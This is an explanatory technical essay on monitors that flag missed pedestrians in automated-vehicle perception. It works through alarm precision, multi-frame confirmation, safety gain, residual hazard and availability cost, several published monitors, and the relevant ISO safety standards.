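An alarm improves safety only if the vehicle or robot reacts to it in time and in a suitable way. Suppose a small bus with a 30-frame-per-second camera is passing a row of parked cars. In one frame, the part detector finds a head above a car's bonnet, but there is no person box around it. The bus's software has to determine whether the head is real, whether the person could move into the bus's path, and what to do in the meantime.

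### What the vehicle can do

The software doesn't need to react to a head on a balcony, so it has to estimate where the person is. The size of the head gives a rough distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a head 23 centimetres high appears 10 pixels high at 23 metres. If the head box is 2 pixels too small or too large, the estimate becomes 29 or 19 metres, so a sensor that measures distance directly gives a better estimate.

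*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev et al., 2026) describes an emergency brake that works separately from the car's main software. It has its own lidar and ignores everything outside the corridor that the car's body will sweep along its planned path. In simulated drives towards an obstacle at the corridor's outer edge, the brake detected the obstacle every time and the car never hit it. When the brake monitored a simpler, parallelogram-shaped region instead, it still detected the obstacle every time, but the car hit it in 36.1% of the trials because, on tight bends, the obstacle entered that region too late for the car to stop. A monitor that eventually detects every person can therefore still be too slow to protect them.

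The mildest response is to check again. The software can crop the area around the head at full resolution and run a detector on it, which takes little compute because the area is small. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest using a sharper sensor for the doubtful region, even if it is too slow or uses too much energy to run constantly. Lidar can show whether something solid is there, but it may not distinguish a person from a coat rack.

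Slowing down gives the car more time for these checks. Under the same braking assumptions as before, a car that slows from 50 to 40 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop instead of 28. If the alarm is false, the passengers lose a few seconds.

Handing control to a person works only if that person has time to understand the situation. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be dangerous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Stopping isn't always safe for robots either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, gives the examples of a robot balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. The robot may have to put down the load or let go of the person before it stops.

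### Adding a person and deleting one

An unmatched part is a reason to add a person to the list of detected people, and an unsupported detection is a reason to delete one. Schwaiger and colleagues point out that either correction can introduce a new error. A wrong addition creates a ghost, and the vehicle may brake needlessly. A wrong deletion removes a real person the detector had found, and the vehicle may drive on as if nobody were there.

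A simple rule shows how sure the monitor has to be. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, C_miss the harm from ignoring a right alarm, and C_false the harm from reacting to a wrong one. Reacting is worthwhile if

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

If one alarm in ten is right, reacting reduces expected harm as long as a needless reaction does less than a ninth of the harm of ignoring a real person. Gentle slowing easily meets this condition on most roads. Hard braking in dense traffic may not, because the car behind could hit the vehicle.

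Deleting a correct detection does more harm than keeping a false one. In the 2023 experiment, the YOLOX monitor with a separate part detector flagged 146 false detections on COCO and 102 correct ones. Deleting all the flagged boxes would reduce harm overall only if keeping a false box did at least 70% as much harm as deleting a real person, which is hard to defend for a vehicle. A safer design keeps the flagged detection in the list and checks the same spot with another sensor. Until that check is complete, the vehicle can slow down gently instead of braking hard.

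### When missed people are rare

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how often the detector misses someone. In the same YOLOX test, 3,221 of the 11,691 images contained a missed person, and the monitor raised an alarm on 1,283 of them (an alarm recall r of 39.8%). It also raised 228 false alarms on the 8,470 images without a missed person (a false alarm rate f of 2.7%), so 85% of its alarms were right.

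In service, far fewer frames should contain a missed person. If their share is q and the two rates stay the same, alarm precision is

r × q / [r × q + f × (1 − q)]

With q = 1%, 100 of every 10,000 frames are faulty. The monitor raises about 40 correct alarms on these and about 267 false ones on the other 9,900, so its precision falls to 13%. At 30 frames a second, that is about 0.8 false alarms per second. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to drop to 0.4%, about a seventh of the measured value.

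The rates would probably differ on the road. Every COCO test image contains people, and some false alarms may come from an arm or leg that sticks out of a correct box. This can't happen on an empty road, so the false alarm rate there could be much lower. But fences, signs and branches might produce ghost parts that are rare in everyday photographs. A developer has to measure the rate on many hours of video from the intended routes.

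A second check can recover much of the lost precision. If another sensor confirmed 80% of the correct alarms and only 10% of the false ones, 32 correct and about 27 false alarms would remain of the original 307, and precision would rise from 13% to about 55%. However, 8 of the 40 correct alarms would be lost. The calculation assumes that the second sensor's errors don't have the same causes as the part detector's.

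### Confirmation over several frames

The software can also wait until an alarm has lasted several frames. It should link the parts from frame to frame and require them to stay in about the same place, since a ghost on the left in one frame doesn't confirm one on the right in the next.

If false alarms in successive frames were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.027³, or about 1 in 50,000. Requiring three in a row would then reduce false alarms from almost one per second to about one every half hour. Correct alarms would also become rarer, but a missed person usually stays in view for a while. With an alarm recall of 40% per frame, the chance of three alarms in a row within one second (30 frames) would be about 72%.

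Successive frames are strongly correlated, however. A coat rack that looks like a torso in one frame looks much the same a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The same 2.7% of frames then form episodes that last ten frames on average, and a new episode begins about every 12 seconds. Since 81% of episodes last at least three frames, requiring three consecutive frames only increases the interval between false alarms to about 15 seconds. Requiring 30 frames would increase it to over four minutes, but that takes a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres.

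Correlation also limits the benefit of waiting for correct alarms. If the part detector can't recognise a person in a dark coat, it probably won't recognise them in the next 29 frames either. Frames half a second apart would provide more independent evidence, because the vehicle sees the scene from a different position in each, but they take longer to collect.

How long a system can wait depends on its design. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives the example of a car whose tracker keeps track of a detected vehicle until the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. Five more misses lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead. At 10 frames a second, the first nine misses take about a second, so the monitor could wait for two or three frames. This margin doesn't exist for a person who has never been detected, because the tracker isn't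 tracking them.

The emergency brake of Pan and colleagues requires two or three consecutive lidar scans, taken at ten scans a second, before it brakes. But it brakes at once for newly detected objects that are very close and block much of the path. In simulations with a small target crossing the path at walking or running pace, it braked needlessly in 1.12% of the harmless cases and gave no brake command in 24.2% of the collisions that an immediate reaction would have prevented.

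Pan and colleagues accept this trade-off because the main software should handle most crossings. They didn't test the system without confirmation, so it's unclear how many of the missed collisions result from waiting for confirmation rather than from other cautious settings. The 24.2% counts cases with no braking command rather than cases that end in a collision. On average, a command came only 0.35 seconds before the car would have hit the target without braking. At 15 km/h, the car is then about 1.5 metres from the target and needs at least 2 metres to stop, although braking may still give the target time to move out of the way.

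### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Alarm precision and alarm recall don't show what happens to the vehicle. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three measures for the monitored system. They give each situation a safety score S and a mission score M, which reflects how well the vehicle does its job. Averaged over all test situations,

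safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it

residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor

availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored detector, which is the same for every monitor.

In the simplest version, an image gets a safety score of 0 if it has an error but no alarm, and 1 otherwise. Its mission score is 0 if there is a false alarm, and 1 otherwise. The safety gain is the share of all images with a correct alarm, the residual hazard is the share with a missed alarm, and the availability cost is the share with a false alarm. The table applies these measures to the YOLOX monitor.

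| Measure | COCO test | If 1% of frames contain a missed person |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.110 | 0.004 |
| Residual hazard | 0.166 | 0.006 |
| Availability cost | 0.020 | 0.027 |

On COCO, the gain from catching missed people is more than five times the loss from false alarms, but when misses are rare, the loss is almost seven times the gain. The monitor can still be useful in that case, because preventing a serious accident may be worth thousands of brief slowdowns. The simple scores give every missed person and every false alarm the same weight, so a developer has to replace them with scores that reflect the real consequences.

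Guerin and colleagues show how much this choice matters. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a car with a YOLOv5 detector. Most of the 53 runs had disturbances such as smoke, rain or sun glare. The monitor looked for low contrast and for boxes that appeared suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. When they scored it image by image, the monitor seemed to work well, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But when they scored accidents and driving time, it prevented only half the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15% of the runs, or about eight, so the estimate of half is based on very few cases.

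Availability fell so far because the first alarm ended the run. The part-based monitor would have a similar problem under these rules. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 2.7% of frames, the first would come after about 37 frames on average, and more than 80% of a 220-frame run would be lost. A car that slows down, checks and drives on would lose much less of the run.

False alarms can also reduce safety directly. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that checks emergency landing sites for a drone. If the monitor wrongly rejects a safe site and there is no other, the drone comes down by parachute wherever it is. For some images, the safety gain was therefore negative.

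Salvi and colleagues applied the three measures to a newer monitor that learns readable fuzzy rules instead of detecting objects or parts. The rules use the weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur to predict whether a YOLOv5 detector is likely to miss something. The table shows the results for hazardous misses, defined here as failing to detect a stopped car ahead.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
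|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the others, but its safety gain on hazardous misses was zero. It rarely interrupted the car because it rarely raised an alarm. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by raising false alarms on 77% of the images.

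The test is also too small to rank the monitors. About 2,285 images were within the permitted driving conditions, and a hazard of 0.005 corresponds to only about 11 of them. The safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same number in every row, but the sums range from 0.0038 to 0.0057, so the monitors may not all have been tested on the same images.

For any kind of miss, the fuzzy monitor's safety gain was 0.018 and its residual hazard 0.397, so it caught about 4% of the faulty images. General conditions such as rain or darkness are evidently poor predictors of whether the detector has missed something in a particular image.

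### Other monitors for missed objects

*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) looks for cars that a detector found in one image but not in a closely related one. In video, a tracker follows each detected car and predicts its position in the next frame. With two side-by-side cameras, a program calculates where a car in the right image should appear in the left one. If the detector reports nothing at the predicted place, it may have missed the car.

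Many of these mismatches come from tracking errors or poor distance estimates, so a second program judges whether each one is a real miss from 11 or 12 features, such as its position, size and overlap with other boxes. On KITTI street scenes with video, average precision for recognising real misses was 0.87 to 0.94, depending on the detector, compared with 0.65 to 0.87 when every mismatch was treated as a miss. With two cameras, it was 0.77 to 0.88, compared with 0.54 to 0.81.

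These scores cover only cars that produced a mismatch, so they leave out any car that the detector misses in every frame and in both cameras. The method is also better suited to analyzing recorded drives than to emergency braking. Ramanagopal and colleagues note that finding a car ten frames after it pulls out of a driveway may be too late. A part check could raise an alarm in the first frame if the part detector finds part of the car.

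Consistent errors cause similar trouble for other checks that track objects over time. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) added random noise to the positions of objects in a pedestrian scenario. Their checks of each object's history raised false alarms less than 0.5% of the time. But when they shifted all the objects by a constant distance, these checks missed the error because the history remained consistent. Checks against sensor data detected the shift if it was large enough.

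Radar can also test whether a reported object fits the measurements. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) takes the position, size and direction that a neural network estimated for a vehicle and calculates the radar echoes such a vehicle should produce. If the real echoes differ too much, the program corrects the direction. This made the direction about 19% more accurate on 1,192 radar frames. Like the search for unsupported detections, this check starts from a reported object, so it can't find one that the network missed.

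Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), a monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues, raised the share of people found on COCO from 64.3% to 84.5% by rejecting doubtful images. Its setting was meant to reject only 5% of the images in which the detector missed no one.

That 5% leaves out the correctly rejected images, and the paper doesn't report the total rejection rate. The test images contain 10,777 people, of whom the detector found about 6,930. In the accepted images it found 84.5% of the people, so even if all 6,930 were in those images, they can contain at most about 8,200 people. At least about 24% of all the people were in rejected images. A vehicle that met such scenes would very often have to slow down or find another source of information, although a camera on a quiet road would see fewer crowds.

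The benefit shrinks on unfamiliar kinds of images. The table shows the percentage of people the detector found, both in all images and in only the images each monitor accepted. The last column gives the best result among five simpler monitors.

| Images | All images | Accepted by KGFP | Accepted by the best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3 | 84.5 | 69.1 |
| Rain, snow or fog | 66.1 | 71.4 | 68.3 |
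| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 36.2 | 33.4 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 29.5 | 34.1 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 19.3 | 15.4 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 11.9 | 11.2 |

In the tattoo images that KGFP accepted, the detector still missed 88% of the people. A good monitor would have rejected nearly all of these images. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the alarm threshold from COCO for all the other images, as a deployed system would have to, but they don't report how many of those it rejected when the detector had missed no one. In rain, snow and fog, the conditions that matter most for vehicles, the share of missed people among accepted images fell by only about 16%, compared with 57% on COCO.

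### What a fair comparison needs

KGFP's 84.5% is the share of people the detector found in accepted images, whereas the YOLOX part check's 40% alarm recall is the share of faulty images on which the monitor raised an alarm, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A monitor can raise the share of people found by rejecting crowded images, where most of the missed people are.

The tests also differ in the detector, the images and the size of the people included. The 2023 test left out people who appear small. Ramanagopal and colleagues tested the detection of cars in street scenes, and their average precision excludes misses that produced no mismatch. These numbers therefore can't be used to rank the methods.

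For a fair comparison, all the monitors would have to run on the same video and the same saved detections, with one definition of a missed person. Developers would set each monitor's threshold on separate recordings so that it raised, say, one false alarm an hour. They could then compare the share of missed people for whom each monitor raised an alarm, how soon it did so and how much computing time it used. The baselines should include a well-tuned second person detector and a monitor that raises alarms at random.

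The comparison should also record which missed people each monitor catches. A part check that found only a third of them would still be a valuable addition if KGFP overlooked those people. The part check's alarm also gives a location in the image, so the software can check that location in later frames or compare it with the planned path. KGFP's alarm doesn't allow this because it applies to the whole image.

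Finally, the best monitors should be tested with the vehicle's real responses, at least in a simulator. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulated drives revealed safety violations that tests on separate images had missed.

### What safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. A typical case is a working camera and a correctly installed detector missing a person wrapped in a blanket. Developers must look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Developers must define safety requirements for the component, use suitable data, and provide a safety argument backed by evidence. The argument must remain valid while the vehicle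 is in use. Neither framework is specific to part checks.

The requirements are difficult to write for perception. Ferreira and colleagues contrast perception with an industrial robot that must not collide with people, where a program can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. There is no comparable formula for recognising a pedestrian from pixels. Engert and colleagues mention a monitor that another group developed because ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, assume more complete requirements than AI perception has. The rule that every visible head must belong to a detected person could serve as a partial requirement, since a program can test it in every frame. A developer would also have to specify how quickly the vehicle must react when the rule is broken, and show that the reaction is safe.

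The safety argument must then connect the detector's errors to accidents. Salvi and colleagues give an example for a car that drives at 40 km/h, processes 10 frames a second and meets a stopped car every 500 metres. It covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the probability of such an encounter in any given frame is about 0.0022. They estimate the detector's miss rate at 0.23 and cautiously assume that every miss causes a crash. Multiplying the two gives 0.0005 crashes per frame, or one about every three minutes. This is far too pessimistic, because a crash in their scenario requires 14 misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be 0.23 to the fourteenth power, or roughly one in a billion. That is far too low, since a detector that misses a car in one frame is likely to miss it in the next as well. The true value has to be estimated from recorded sequences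 of misses, and the effect of a monitor has to be measured on the same sequences.
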